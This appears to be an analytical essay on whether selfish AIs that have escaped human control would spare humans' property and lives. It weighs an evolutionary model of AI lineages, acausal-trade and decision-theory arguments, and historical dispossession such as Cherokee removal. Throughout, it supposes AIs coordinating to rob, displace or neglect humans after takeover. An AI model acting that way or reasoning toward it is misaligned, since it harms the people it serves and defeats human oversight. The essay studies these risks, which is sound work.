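Solving for f gives the share of helping that selection favours:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

If the result is below 0, selection favours no helping, and if it is above 1, every instance should help. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge, p/c, is the value of helping as insurance, which rises if failures are common and falls if helping is burdensome. Leakage is the incentive to help that the lineage loses because humans also restore some instances that never helped. Substitution reflects the lineage's ability to repair itself, which makes human repairs less valuable.

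The theorem also covers rewards in normal cycles, where humans give each instance they favour an extra B, measured as a fraction of its normal earnings. Selection favours helping by every instance if r·B is at least c, because the reward then covers the cost. If humans reward and repair blindly, so that s is one half, selection does not favour helping by any instance.

### A lineage that helps a little

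Suppose shared failures occur in 2 per cent of cycles, helping reduces fitness by 5 per cent, and humans judge correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the lineage can provide a fifth of the repair capacity that humans offer, the hedge is 0.02/0.05 = 0.40, leakage is 0.98 × 0.05/0.9 = 0.054, and substitution is 0.98 × 0.2/0.9 = 0.218. Selection then favours having about 13 per cent of instances help. The table shows how this share depends on accuracy and self-repair.

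| s | hA/hH | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.054 | 0.218 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.054 | 0.348 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.210 | 0.280 | 0 |

With hH set to 1, a lineage that never helps keeps 25 per cent of its instances after a failure. One that helps at the favoured rate keeps 36.5 per cent and loses 0.6 per cent of its growth in normal cycles. If every instance helped, the lineage would keep all its instances after a failure but lose 5 per cent in every other cycle, and would end up worse off than if none had helped.

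The advantage is real but tiny. The lineage with the best rate of helping would take, on average, about 540 cycles to double in size relative to one that never helped. At four cycles a year, that is 135 years, and conditions are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

Helping at 5 per cent is also a smaller sacrifice than respecting valuable property. In the earlier example, an AI that left humans alone gave up 4 of the 14 it could have had, or about 29 per cent. With a sacrifice that large, the hedge is only 0.07, and selection stops favouring restraint once the lineage's repair capacity passes 1.4 per cent of what humans offer.

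Even the 5 per cent case assumes that instances act independently. If all instances of a lineage act together, the lineage can't insure itself by having only a few of them help. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either all of them helping or none. With the figures above, it favours all of them helping only if the lineage's own repair capacity is below about 3 per cent of what humans offer, instead of 32 per cent. Lineages that coordinate well would therefore have less reason to help.

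Self-repair will probably improve too. Each unit of resources put into helping yields r·hH/c, or 18, units of restoration after a failure. If a unit put into the lineage's own repair systems yielded more than that, selection would favour self-repair and eliminate helping. The ratio can also rise without better technology, because a growing AI population has to share human repairs if humans can make only a fixed number of them. Starting from a ratio of 0.2, selection would stop favouring helping once the population had grown by about 59 per cent. This wouldn't apply to a software patch, which can repair any number of copies at once.

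Humans may also stop judging carefully which AIs helped, because judging takes effort and everyone benefits from the good behaviour that results. Lo and Zhao find that if all the benefits are shared, selection among humans removes those who make the effort. Governments could pay inspectors out of taxes, but the model doesn't include this remedy.

### Benefits that every lineage shares

AIs that look after people could benefit from doing so, since a richer and healthier human population could maintain more power stations and data centres. Lo and Zhao show that this isn't enough for selection to favour them, because selection compares lineages with one another and the benefit reaches all of them. Suppose the helpers make humans so productive that every lineage grows 20 per cent faster. The helpers still fall behind the other lineages by 5 per cent a cycle.

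This is a problem for any argument that AIs will protect humans because the AI economy as a whole would suffer without them. The 100 AIs in the earlier example faced the same difficulty, but each of them could see that it gained by robbing humans. Under selection, robbers become more common whether or not they see that they gain.

### Enough help to survive

Selection may favour some helping without preventing human extinction. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful instances raise human population growth and unhelpful ones lower it, and that both effects increase as AIs come to outnumber people. If these effects can increase without limit, and an unhelpful instance does as much harm as a helpful one does good, at least half of all instances must help for humans to survive. The 13 per cent share that selection favours would be enough only if each helpful instance did nearly seven times as much good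 as each unhelpful one did harm. If the favoured share is too low and AIs can outgrow humans without needing humans to repair them, the human population in the model eventually falls to zero.

The harm is an assumption, since AIs that didn't help humans might not hurt them either. Humans would then keep growing at their own rate without help. But if AIs expand onto farmland or use electricity that people need, ignoring humans could do a great deal of harm.

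AIs' dependence on humans for repairs can protect people even where selection favours AIs that help too little. If AIs can't restore themselves at all and fewer humans means fewer repairs, then as the human population declines, the AI population shrinks after each failure. The AIs' harmful influence shrinks too, and humans don't die out. But AIs that can repair themselves to some extent may be able to keep growing in number while humans decline.

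Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they chose for illustration. They assumed unlimited AI influence, no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9 per cent of the combinations and enough helping in 2.4 per cent. Adding a regular reward worth 20 per cent of normal earnings raised the share with enough helping to 36.4 per cent. These results suggest that regular rewards are a much more dependable incentive than repairs after rare failures, though the percentages aren't forecasts.

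How AIs behave soon after humans lose control may be a poor guide to how they behave later. In simulations where human control had first made helping common, helpers averaged at least 87 per cent of the AI population during the next human generation of 50 cycles. In one case, selection favoured a share of only 20 per cent, below the third that humans needed. The median time to approach the favoured share ranged from 12 to 45 human generations. People could therefore live among helpful AIs for centuries while selection slowly made helpers less common.

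### What enforcement among AIs would have to do

In this model, humans reward the helpers, and norms among AIs play no part. For such norms to replace human repairs, other lineages would have to penalise AIs that don't help humans, so that not helping reduced growth more than helping does. Lo and Zhao don't model this, but they calculate how large a penalty humans would have to impose when there are no failures or rewards. If helping reduces an AI's growth by a fraction c and inspectors misjudge a fraction e of AIs, the penalty must remove more than c/(1 − 2e + c·e) of a non-helper's growth. When c and e are both 5 per cent, the threshold is about 5.5 per cent. Lineages that traded with one another could probably impose a penalty that large by refusing to deal with offenders, and they might judge one another more accurately than humans could.

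But a lineage that spent 0.1 per cent of its resources on enforcement would, over 50 cycles, fall about 5 per cent behind one that left enforcement to others. The enforcers would therefore have to penalise lineages that didn't enforce the rule. Boyd and Richerson's result implies that such penalties could also sustain a rule against wasting resources on humans. If groups of lineages with different rules competed, a group that made every member spend 5 per cent of its resources on humans would fall behind a group that spent nothing on them, unless humans gave something in return.

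Cooperation among AIs could even remove the incentive that human repairs provide. Lineages with different weights and hardware would often fail at different times, so they would gain by agreeing to restore one another. If they did this whether or not a lineage had helped humans, their repairs would count towards hA. In the worked case, raising hA from 20 to 32 per cent of what humans offer would be enough to stop selection favouring any help to humans. To protect humans, the lineages would have to refuse repairs to those that hadn't helped humans, even though each could gain a partner by making an exception.

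## Would AIs spare the weak in the hope that stronger minds will spare them?

AIs have little reason to punish one another for neglecting humans, but a mind stronger than all of them might punish them for it. An AI that dominated the Earth could still be much weaker than an unrelated AI built later, a distant civilisation or, if it lived in a simulation, whoever was running the simulation. If that stronger mind would treat the AI as the AI had treated humans, the AI would have a selfish reason to treat humans well. Unlike the AIs in Assadi's argument, which fear becoming obsolete among neighbours they know, this AI fears minds it has never met.

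### Good's rule

The statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", apparently proposed such a rule. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe it because its game-theoretic payoff was so hard to articulate. He remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it, so we have only Vinge's paraphrase, without Good's reasons.

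It is hard to say what an AI would gain by sparing humans, because they can't repay it and a stronger mind owes it nothing for doing so. Taken literally, the rule "spare the weak" gives an AI no incentive to spare humans, because a stronger mind that followed the rule would spare every weaker AI, including those that had robbed humans. To deter robbery, the stronger mind would have to spare only the AIs that had themselves spared the weak.

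### If the stronger mind can find out

One way to supply the missing incentive is causal. A stronger mind finds evidence of how the AI treated humans and uses it to decide how to treat the AI.

In the earlier example, leaving humans alone was worth 100 to each AI, and robbing them together was worth 140. Suppose that robbery also creates a chance x that a stronger mind will take everything before the AI has used any of it. Robbery is then worth 140(1 − x), so restraint is the better choice only if x is at least 29 per cent. The AI loses everything only if a stronger mind turns up, learns what the AI did and punishes it. If each step has an even chance once the previous one has happened, x is only 12.5 per cent. But if human property is worth 0.04 a period instead of 4, an x of 0.4 per cent is enough to make restraint the better choice.

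The AI must also be patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, the payoffs it expects after the first 50 periods make up about half a per cent of the total value of its future. A civilisation that might arrive in a million years would not deter such an AI, though it might deter one that cared equally about paperclips whenever they were made.

Later AIs on Earth could probably read the records, unless the earlier ones destroyed them, and simulators could watch everything. But a selfish stronger mind would gain as much by robbing a well-behaved AI as by robbing a badly behaved one. It would hold back only if it feared a still stronger mind that would judge it in the same way. A mind that knew it was the strongest would have no such fear. The next strongest, knowing this, could not protect itself by behaving well, so it would lose its reason to spare weaker minds, and so would each mind below it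 in turn. Cooperation fails in the same way in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The hope of being spared can therefore protect the weak only if minds at every level remain unsure whether anyone is above them.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives AIs reasons to be unsure whether stronger minds exist. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the most influence over everything that exists. They might be simulators, advanced civilisations in a vast or infinite universe, gods, or superintelligences that humans will create. He thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms, much as countries do. Anyone whose interests the host can affect would then have a self-interested reason to respect those norms, and he expects superintelligences to recognise such reasons.

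The draft doesn't claim that the norms would protect the weak. Bostrom suggests that the host might care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is, and an AI that had robbed its makers might seem uncooperative. But he allows that the norms could reflect the preferences of the host's members in proportion to their power or resources. If most members were AIs that had escaped their makers' control and happened to share a goal, they might prefer humans to produce another AI of that kind. Bostrom also criticises an exclusive focus on human welfare, so an AI that followed the host's norms wouldn't necessarily put humans first.

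### If nobody can find out

The other way to supply the incentive relies on correlation, the tendency of agents who reason alike to reach the same decision. It doesn't require any evidence to reach the stronger mind.

Suppose A plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself in a sealed room. Neither can see the other or its code. The copy will almost certainly make the same choice as A, so A can expect 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it cheats. The copy needn't be exact. With the payoffs used earlier, A does better on average by cooperating if the other player is more than 71 per cent likely to make the same choice as A, whichever choice that is.

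Many philosophers reject this reasoning because A's choice doesn't affect what the other player does. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) explain the disagreement in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act associated with the best expected outcome. An agent that follows causal decision theory also looks for the best expected outcome, but holds fixed whatever it can't control. A causal agent therefore cheats even against a copy of itself, because cheating leaves it better off whatever the copy has done.

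In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher applies correlational reasoning to ethics. He argues that an agent should do what it would selfishly want everyone in a similar situation to do, because similar agents will reach the same judgment about which act is best. The same argument could apply to an AI deciding whether to rob humans, who are weaker than it is. Somewhere a stronger mind may be deciding whether to rob AIs like this one. If the two reason alike, the AI's decision to spare humans is evidence that the stronger mind will spare the AI. The AI therefore spares humans if it values that evidence more than what humans own.

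The requirement is the same as before, except that x now measures how much worse the AI's prospects look if it finds itself robbing humans. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is at a stronger mind's mercy, and that deciding to rob makes it 10 percentage points less confident that such a mind would spare it. Then x is 5 per cent, which is too little to protect property worth 4 a period but more than enough for property worth 0.04.

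AIs may not reason this way. An AI whose partners can predict its behaviour has an ordinary causal reason to become an agent that keeps its bargains. But in a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni denies that such an agent would also cooperate where its behaviour can't influence anyone's predictions. Where that cooperation puts an agent at a disadvantage, he expects selection to disfavour it. A lineage that gave up resources because its choices correlated with those of distant minds would be outcompeted by one that didn't, and the distant minds couldn't restore its position on Earth.

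### Who reasons alike about what?

An AI that accepts correlational reasoning still has to decide which choices are similar to its own. If it sees its choice as whether to spare weaker beings, then a stronger mind deciding whether to spare AIs faces a similar choice. But if it sees its choice as whether to spare the species that built it, the stronger mind may have no such choice to make.

A selfish AI would prefer all similar minds to follow the rule "spare weaker AIs, but not humans", since this would protect it and still let it rob people. But it might not favour that rule if it didn't know which weaker beings a stronger mind would spare. The stronger mind might protect only AIs with some ability this one lacked, or might not be an AI at all. A rule that covers any being with goals and property is safer for an AI that can't predict which narrower rule would leave it out. This gives AIs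 a better reason to include humans than they have when dealing only with one another, because AIs on Earth can see whether a narrower rule would protect them. This reason also weakens as the AI learns more. Bostrom similarly suggests that humanity's prudential reasons to follow cosmic norms may depend on uncertainties that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have.

Andrew Critch is more optimistic about which rules distant minds would share. In *Acausal Normalcy* (2023), he argues that civilisations that can't communicate can reach agreements without simulating one another. They can write out arguments about what other reasoners would accept, and results such as Löb's theorem allow these arguments to refer to one another without an endless regress. He expects norms about boundaries to be especially common, because every civilisation can notice a cell membrane, a fence or a firewall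 and wonder whether to cross it without consent. If AIs followed such a norm towards people, it would protect people's bodies and property.

But Critch strongly suspects that these norms are not compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, and he says they do not solve the problem of human survival. In a reply to the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai points out that many civilisations may have lost control of their AIs, so much of this distant society might consist of such AIs. Another reader expects the most aggressively expanding minds to control most of the resources. If so, the strongest minds may be strong partly because they robbed others. An AI that reasoned as those minds did would rob humans too, and they would have little reason to punish it.

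A reader in another discussion of *Acausal Normalcy* suggests that only those who honestly try to work out the norms and follow them would count as partners, so exploiters would exclude themselves. This would stop exploiters from setting the rules, but an AI would also have fewer, and probably weaker, minds to please.

### Treating humans like a rock

Nate Soares, who with Yudkowsky developed a theory of this family called functional decision theory, denies that such theories would make AIs kind to humans. A philosopher who refereed a paper on functional decision theory for a journal argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory is wrong. In his objection, Soares assumes the theory is right and considers what a selfish agent would do with it.

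Soares points out that an agent of this kind cooperates only when it expects to get more of what it wants. In a single prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent cheats, because the rock's move doesn't depend on the agent's. He thinks humans are in the rock's position. People who can't tell whether a confined AI would keep its promises will release trustworthy and treacherous AIs alike, so an AI gains nothing by being trustworthy.

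Soares allows an exception that is close to Good's rule. The agent would cooperate with the rock if it expected most of the agents it met to judge it by how it treated rocks. The question is then how many such judges exist and how much they can offer. Soares doubts that they would offer an AI enough to make up for giving up half of the reachable universe. An AI could make a lot of paperclips from even a single star system, and generous aliens or simulators would have many other causes to support. He also doesn't see why simulators would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for pursuing its own goals well. He thinks an AI might store scans of human brains in case aliens wanted to buy them, but it could do that after killing everyone, so this wouldn't count as protection even in the weak sense.

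### People and pigs

Humans offer a partial test of the argument, since they are stronger than pigs and may soon be weaker than AIs. Filan put it to Assadi that if fear of stronger minds made agents spare the weak, people would stop killing pigs in case AIs later kill people, but they haven't stopped.

Assadi first replied that animals don't take part in any norm against killing. Pigs, cattle and horses sometimes kill humans, and he thought chickens refrained only because they were too weak. Filan answered that this was the wrong kind of reciprocity, since the argument requires people to spare pigs because of what AIs might do, however pigs behave. If, as Assadi's reply implies, beings lose protection by failing to respect others, a stronger mind could also deny humans protection because of how they treat pigs, and an AI that robbed humans might escape punishment.

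His next answer was that people want pigs in particular, because almost nothing else in the universe is as good for them to eat. An AI would have no special use for human bodies, which contain very little of the matter humans control. This is a fair reason to expect AIs to be less interested in killing people than people are in killing pigs. But it isn't a reason to expect AIs to leave land or power stations alone, and Filan noted that people need things outside their bodies to live.

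Assadi's most persuasive answer was that most people have never considered that future AIs might judge them. AIs will know that more AIs are coming, he argued, and nobody in an economy run by AIs could avoid thinking about it. But people who work on AI risk have already thought about it a great deal, and Filan believed that most of them still aren't vegetarian, though more of them are than in the general public. Those who don't eat meat may simply care about animals, which a selfish AI would not.

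This doesn't show that AIs would ignore stronger minds, because someone can expect powerful AIs and still reasonably doubt that they will care what one person ate. But an AI could have the same doubt about a distant civilisation, and sparing the weak would usually mean giving up much more than a person does by not eating a pork chop.

### Beside the ordinary fear of expropriation

Assadi himself accepts coordination between parties that can simulate each other, but not with a party about which one knows nothing. Otherwise, he says, anyone could invent a being with any preferences and would then have to trade with it. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. One objection to the wager is that another god might punish the same belief. Filan replied that some beings are more likely than others, because evolution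 limits what civilisations are like and would rarely produce beings that specifically wanted to disrupt cooperation. Assadi answered that a being with opposed goals could punish the same behaviour without specifically wanting to disrupt cooperation.

Stronger minds might have opposed goals, which matters because x is a net figure. If there is a 3 per cent chance that one such mind would ruin an AI for robbing humans and a 2 per cent chance that another would ruin it for wasting resources on them, little of the deterrent remains. An agent can at least observe whom AIs on Earth punish.

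Still, the hope of mercy from stronger minds could restrain AIs where the ordinary fear of expropriation can't. It could restrain a single AI with no rivals, or a society of AIs that had agreed to rob humans and could trust one another completely. A strong enough outsider could punish them all, so acting together wouldn't make them safe.

Whether this hope would lead AIs to spare humans depends on how much they would have to give up. While humans own most of what AIs want, the remote and uncertain prospect of being judged by a stronger mind is very unlikely to outweigh the gain from taking it. Once AIs are thousands of times richer than humans, they might give up so little by leaving them a small territory that even a slight net chance of being judged would justify it. The hope of mercy is therefore a weak reason to expect humans to keep their present property, and a somewhat better reason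 to expect AIs that have already taken most of it to leave the survivors enough to live on.

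## How have groups with firm rules among themselves treated weaker outsiders?

Conquerors have often taken most of what a weaker people owned and left the survivors enough to live on. Guive Assadi argues that they rarely took everything, and often hurt themselves when they did. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* They write that people didn't respect the property of other cultures until relatively recently. Those people had firm property laws among themselves.

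Four features of a case affect what it implies for humans among AIs. Assadi's argument concerns groups that share a legal order, so robbery between groups that never shared one is weaker evidence against him. If the strong needed the work of the weak, their restraint is little evidence of how they would treat people whose work nobody needs. A sharp dividing line between the groups makes it easier to regard a robbery as a special case. A robbery that made the strong distrust one another would support Assadi's claim that AIs would fear being robbed next.

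| Case | Shared legal order | Strong needed their work | Sharp line | Taking unsettled rules among the strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European claims in the Americas | Treaties, no common courts | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Cherokee removal | Treaties, some access to courts | No | Yes | Not for about 30 years |
| Tasmania | In name only | No | Yes | No |
| Princely India | Treaties | Yes | Yes | No, but it helped provoke a rebellion |
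| Retired people | Yes | No | No | Rarely tried |
| Animals | No | Some species | Yes | No |

### An agreement about other people's land

The European powers in the Americas made a bargain close to the one that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine between two AIs. John Marshall, the Chief Justice of the United States, described it in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823). The powers all wanted the same continent, and to avoid fighting over it, they accepted that discovery gave the discovering government title against every other European government. This rule applied only "as between themselves". Each discoverer would settle its own relations with the inhabitants, and no other power could interfere.

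The rule didn't stop the European powers from fighting each other. The English took the Dutch colony by force, and Britain and France fought a long war that ended in 1763. But they fought over who had discovered which land and how much territory a discovery covered, and none of them argued that the land belonged to the people living on it. Native nations gained from the rivalry because each power wanted them as allies, but they lost much of that advantage when France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi.

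Under the rule, the inhabitants could stay on their land but could sell it only to the government that claimed it. Suppose a tract is worth 2 to its owners and 10 to each of several foreign buyers. If the buyers compete, the price will approach 10, but if they agree that only one of them may buy, that buyer can offer slightly more than 2. By agreeing not to bid against one another, AIs could similarly take much of the value of human property without seizing anything.

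Yudkowsky and Soares overstate how completely the strong ignored other cultures' property. Marshall wrote that the colonisers had never entirely disregarded the inhabitants' rights. In 1790, the United States declared purchases of Indian land void unless a public treaty authorised them. In a 1792 letter to David Campbell, Thomas Jefferson worried that seizures of such land could lead to an expensive war. The country was short of money and soldiers at the time, but it grew much stronger, and in 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Indian nations. This history also counts against Assadi's claim that secure property doesn't depend on the balance of hard power.

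Respecting the original owners could even have made the settlers' own property less secure. Marshall observed that almost every title in several of the older colonies depended on a royal grant of land that Indians then occupied. A court that upheld the Indians' ownership would have put those titles in doubt.

Investors also traded claims to land that native nations hadn't given up. According to the dissertation *Yazoo's Settlement*, Georgia sold private companies the right to acquire millions of acres of Indian land in 1789 and again in 1795. The companies had bribed legislators to approve the second sale, so a new legislature cancelled it. In 1810 the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was invalid, because a state couldn't undo its own contract at the expense of later buyers. The judges were protecting investors' confidence in property, as Assadi would expect, but the property was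 a claim on somebody else's land. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, conclude that settlers' property rights grew stronger as Indigenous peoples' property rights grew weaker.

### How much the tribes lost

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compares tribes' historical and present-day lands in the contiguous United States. Tribes once had a documented presence on about 7 million square kilometres. They now have a recognised presence on about 427,000, a reduction of 93.9 per cent. If an area counts once for every tribe that lived there, the reduction is 98.9 per cent. About 42 per cent of the tribes have no recognised land. The others have an average of 2.6 per cent of their former area, and half of them have 0.4 per cent or less.

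The method probably exaggerates the losses of individual tribes. It counts a whole county as a tribe's historical land if the tribe had any territory there, but measures present-day land much more finely. Even if the historical areas were five times too large, the tribes that still have land would have kept only about 13 per cent of their historical land on average.

Assadi acknowledges that the United States took more than most conquerors did. But "total" expropriation is a demanding standard, since a people that keeps 2.6 per cent of its land doesn't meet it. These figures describe the loss of protection in the strong sense, not how many people survived. Members of a tribe without recognised land may also own land privately.

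### Jefferson, Jackson and the Cherokee

Assadi argues that the worst of this dispossession was irrational. He contrasts Andrew Jackson, who expelled the Cherokee in the 1830s, with Jefferson, who wanted Indians to adopt modern farming. Under Jefferson's plan, they would need much less land, and the United States could take the rest without harming them. In the interview with Filan, Assadi estimated that they would need perhaps 10 per cent of their land. He described the plan as a kind of half-coerced sale and called it economically rational, but he didn't claim that it was just.

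The two policies had more in common than this suggests. In 1803, Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, that the government would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at its trading houses, because they would then give up land to pay what they owed. The trading houses would sell at cost to drive out private traders. In the same letter, Jefferson predicted that the Indians would eventually either become citizens or move away, so he already foresaw removal as one possible outcome.

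In Assadi's example of a rational policy, the stronger party takes about nine tenths of the land through trade and debt. If selfish AIs copied this policy, humans might survive and even live better than before, but they would lose most of what they owned.

Many Cherokee did what Jefferson had wanted. Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, found that most households were producing more food than they needed, although advocates of removal had said there was little evidence of Cherokee economic progress. The Cherokee also used American law, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Three years later, federal officials signed a removal treaty with a small group that had no authority to speak for the nation, and in 1838 soldiers drove out most of those who had stayed.

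Being productive didn't protect the Cherokee, because the people who wanted their land didn't need them to work it. Suppose a field yields a harvest worth 9. A ruler who taxes the farmers at one third gets 3 and would lose that income by expelling them. Settlers who take the field and farm it themselves get 9, minus perhaps 4 for their labour and tools, which leaves 5. AIs that could run farms and power stations without people would be in the settlers' position.

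Assadi attributes the expulsion to Jackson's racism and to the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. The second explanation is doubtful, since the government found enough soldiers to remove the Cherokee. It had less reason to use soldiers against settlers, who could vote. In 1807 Congress had authorised the army to remove squatters, but from 1830 it passed laws that gave squatters on public land the first right to buy it.

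Filan worried that AIs might start a similar chain reaction. He imagined each AI having a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing humans, with each robbery giving the others less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would rob humans would be about 39 per cent. Assadi replied that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed its settlers. The US government, however, eventually rewarded the squatters it was supposed to stop.

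### Who paid for removal, and who profited

Removal was expensive for the United States, as Assadi says. *The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) estimates that American taxpayers bore about 44 per cent of the total social costs of removal. The Cherokee's largest loss was land for which they received no compensation. Relative to a year's income, removal cost them more than any major war has cost the American population, even though Gregg and Wishart put the number of deaths well below the usual figure of 4,000.

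The wider programme moved about 80,000 people from many nations across the Mississippi and went far over budget. *'Unworthy Republic' Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of a book by the historian Claudio Saunt, reports that the government budgeted $500,000 and spent about $75 million. An exhibit text published by the history site Bunk puts the final cost at more than 40 times the original estimate.

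But planters and speculators got the land, while taxpayers everywhere paid most of the bill. According to the exhibit text, Mississippi and Alabama soon had more millionaires per head than any other states. A policy can waste public money and still reward the people who press for it. Similarly, taking from humans could benefit a few AIs, even if it hurt AIs overall, if those few could keep what they took while the rest shared the damage.

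Assadi also argues that removal made other tribes reluctant to negotiate, and that this made later wars worse. That is plausible, but many nations kept negotiating. In 1851, more than 100 nations in California signed 18 treaties, which the Senate refused to ratify. Weak groups may have to deal with a partner they distrust because fighting would be worse.

Removal did not frighten investors. This is a more serious problem for Assadi, who told Filan that AIs would hesitate to rob humans because it might disrupt capital markets. In an interview with the history blog Process, Saunt described how bankers in the northeastern states and abroad saw the dispossession as an investment opportunity and financed it through land companies and bonds. Land speculation contributed to the financial panic of 1837, but debt was what hurt investors, and they had little reason to fear being expelled from their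 own homes.

Taking Native American land did eventually help to disrupt cooperation within the stronger group. It opened land for cotton plantations worked by enslaved people, and the conflict over slavery led to the Civil War, which began 31 years after Congress passed the Indian Removal Act. Slaveholders then lost the people they had claimed as property, nearly always without compensation. Few supporters of removal could have foreseen this, and foreseeing it might not have stopped them. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a loss 31 years away has about 4 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

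### Conquered people who kept their property

Assadi's examples of better treatment come from places where the conquerors wanted to rule the existing population. He told Filan that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern. He also said the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn the land into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

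In British India, similarly, some princes whose families had ruled before the British arrived kept their lands and titles throughout British rule. They collected taxes, kept order and supplied soldiers for less than it would have cost the British to do so themselves. In the years before 1857, the British annexed several states, often because a ruler had died without a natural heir, and some of the dispossessed rulers joined that year's rebellion. After defeating it, the British promised to respect the remaining princes' rights and largely stopped annexing their states.

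The British thus found that expropriation hurt their own interests and changed course, much as Assadi would predict. But the princes had armies and subjects, and the British needed their help. The princes' later history is a better guide to what happens to owners whom nobody needs. After independence, India absorbed the princely states and guaranteed the former rulers pensions in its constitution, but it abolished those pensions in 1971. Hyderabad's ruler lost his state in 1948 but kept a pension and a large private fortune, although Assadi says that the royal house lost its property that year. The princes remained wealthy after losing power, which gives Assadi some support. But India also broke its promise to a small, unpopular group without frightening property owners in general.

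Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation was rational for those who carried it out. The island had been cut off from mainland Australia for about 12,000 years, and its small population had lost many technologies. The British colonists wanted the land for sheep and did not need Tasmanian labour. They killed many of the Tasmanians and, in the 1830s, moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi thinks negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no central authority. But the colonial government sent an envoy, George Augustus Robinson, who persuaded many survivors to give up their land in return for promises the government didn't keep.

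Assadi's other explanations are the enormous difference in technology and the lack of a shared property system. He expects humans to be safer because AIs will enter the human economy before the gap becomes that large. However, the British also took most of mainland Australia without treaties, from peoples he describes as much more technologically advanced than the Tasmanians. The lack of a shared property system explains both cases better than the size of the gap does.

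Even a shared system doesn't always protect a minority. Uganda's Asian population owned shops and factories under the same law as everyone else. In 1972, Idi Amin's government expelled most of them and gave many of their businesses to its supporters. The economy suffered badly, which supports Assadi's claim about the cost, but the prospect of it didn't deter Amin.

### Old people with savings

Retired people are the closest existing parallel to humans living off property in an economy run by AIs. Many produce nothing for sale, and the very old could hardly resist a younger majority that wanted their savings. Yet modern states generally protect those savings, which is evidence that owners who do no work can keep their property.

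Assadi told Filan that he didn't want to rely much on this comparison, because people have special norms about the old. The young also have a selfish reason to protect old people's savings, since they expect to retire one day, but no AI expects to become human.

Younger people also inherit from the old. A woman of 40 who expects to inherit her father's house has a reason to defend his title to it, even if she doesn't love him. Humans could recreate this incentive by leaving property to particular AIs, but those AIs would gain if their benefactors died sooner. Families have the same conflict of interest, but affection normally keeps heirs from acting on it.

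There is also no sharp line at which a person becomes old. Someone may retire, take a part-time job and then retire again. Old people vote, and they have relatives and friends throughout the working population. The comparison would be more reassuring if humans and AIs were as mixed as Grace recommends.

### What the law gives animals

People distinguish sharply between themselves and animals, and the two have never shared a legal order. American law largely fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people protect animals only according to human values and taste. The federal Animal Welfare Act covers dogs in laboratories but not pigs raised for food, although pigs, like dogs, are intelligent and can suffer.

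A few courts have gone further. In 2016, a judge in Argentina recognised a chimpanzee named Cecilia as a legal person with rights and ordered her transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary. But in 2022, New York's highest court refused a similar request for an elephant named Happy. Cecilia's case depended on human sympathy, since humans brought it for her and she could offer the judge nothing in return.

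Ordinary property law also protects animals when they matter to an owner. A thief who kills a farmer's cow commits a crime, but the farmer may send it to slaughter. American states let people leave money in trust for a pet, and a court can stop the trustee from spending it on something else. The pet doesn't need to understand the trust or threaten anyone, because a human chose to set it up and courts enforce trusts generally.

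Human property could survive among AIs in a similar way if AIs managed it under the rules they used for their own affairs. But pet trusts exist because some people love their pets. Selfish AIs would have no such reason to create trusts for humans, and would have to decide whether to honour the ones humans had set up.

### Without sympathy or hatred

Sympathy explains little of the leniency shown to Indian princes or Chinese farmers, because their rulers profited from being lenient. Sympathy explains some of the security of the old and nearly all of the protection of animals from their owners. Selfish AIs would therefore be more likely to treat humans as the princes were treated, and only while humans were useful or dangerous.

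Sympathy also came close to preventing Indian removal. In *Unworthy republic*, Saunt argues that removal wasn't inevitable, and that American citizens as well as Indigenous peoples resisted it. The removal bill passed the House by only 102 votes to 97. Party politics affected the vote, but many of the citizens who petitioned against the bill had nothing to gain from its defeat. More than a century later, in 1946, Congress created a commission to hear tribes' claims over lost land, with the power to award money but not to return land. The tribes had no military power by then, so fear can't explain the decision.

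Assadi can fairly reply that selfish AIs would also lack the racism of a man like Jackson. He also argues that property doesn't rest on natural human feelings. Hunter-gatherers expected successful hunters to share their kills, and ridiculed, shunned or sometimes murdered those who refused. Modern societies let people keep far more, so their respect for property must come largely from its usefulness. But while its usefulness explains why members of a society respect one another's property, it doesn't explain why they would respect the property of outsiders they don't need.

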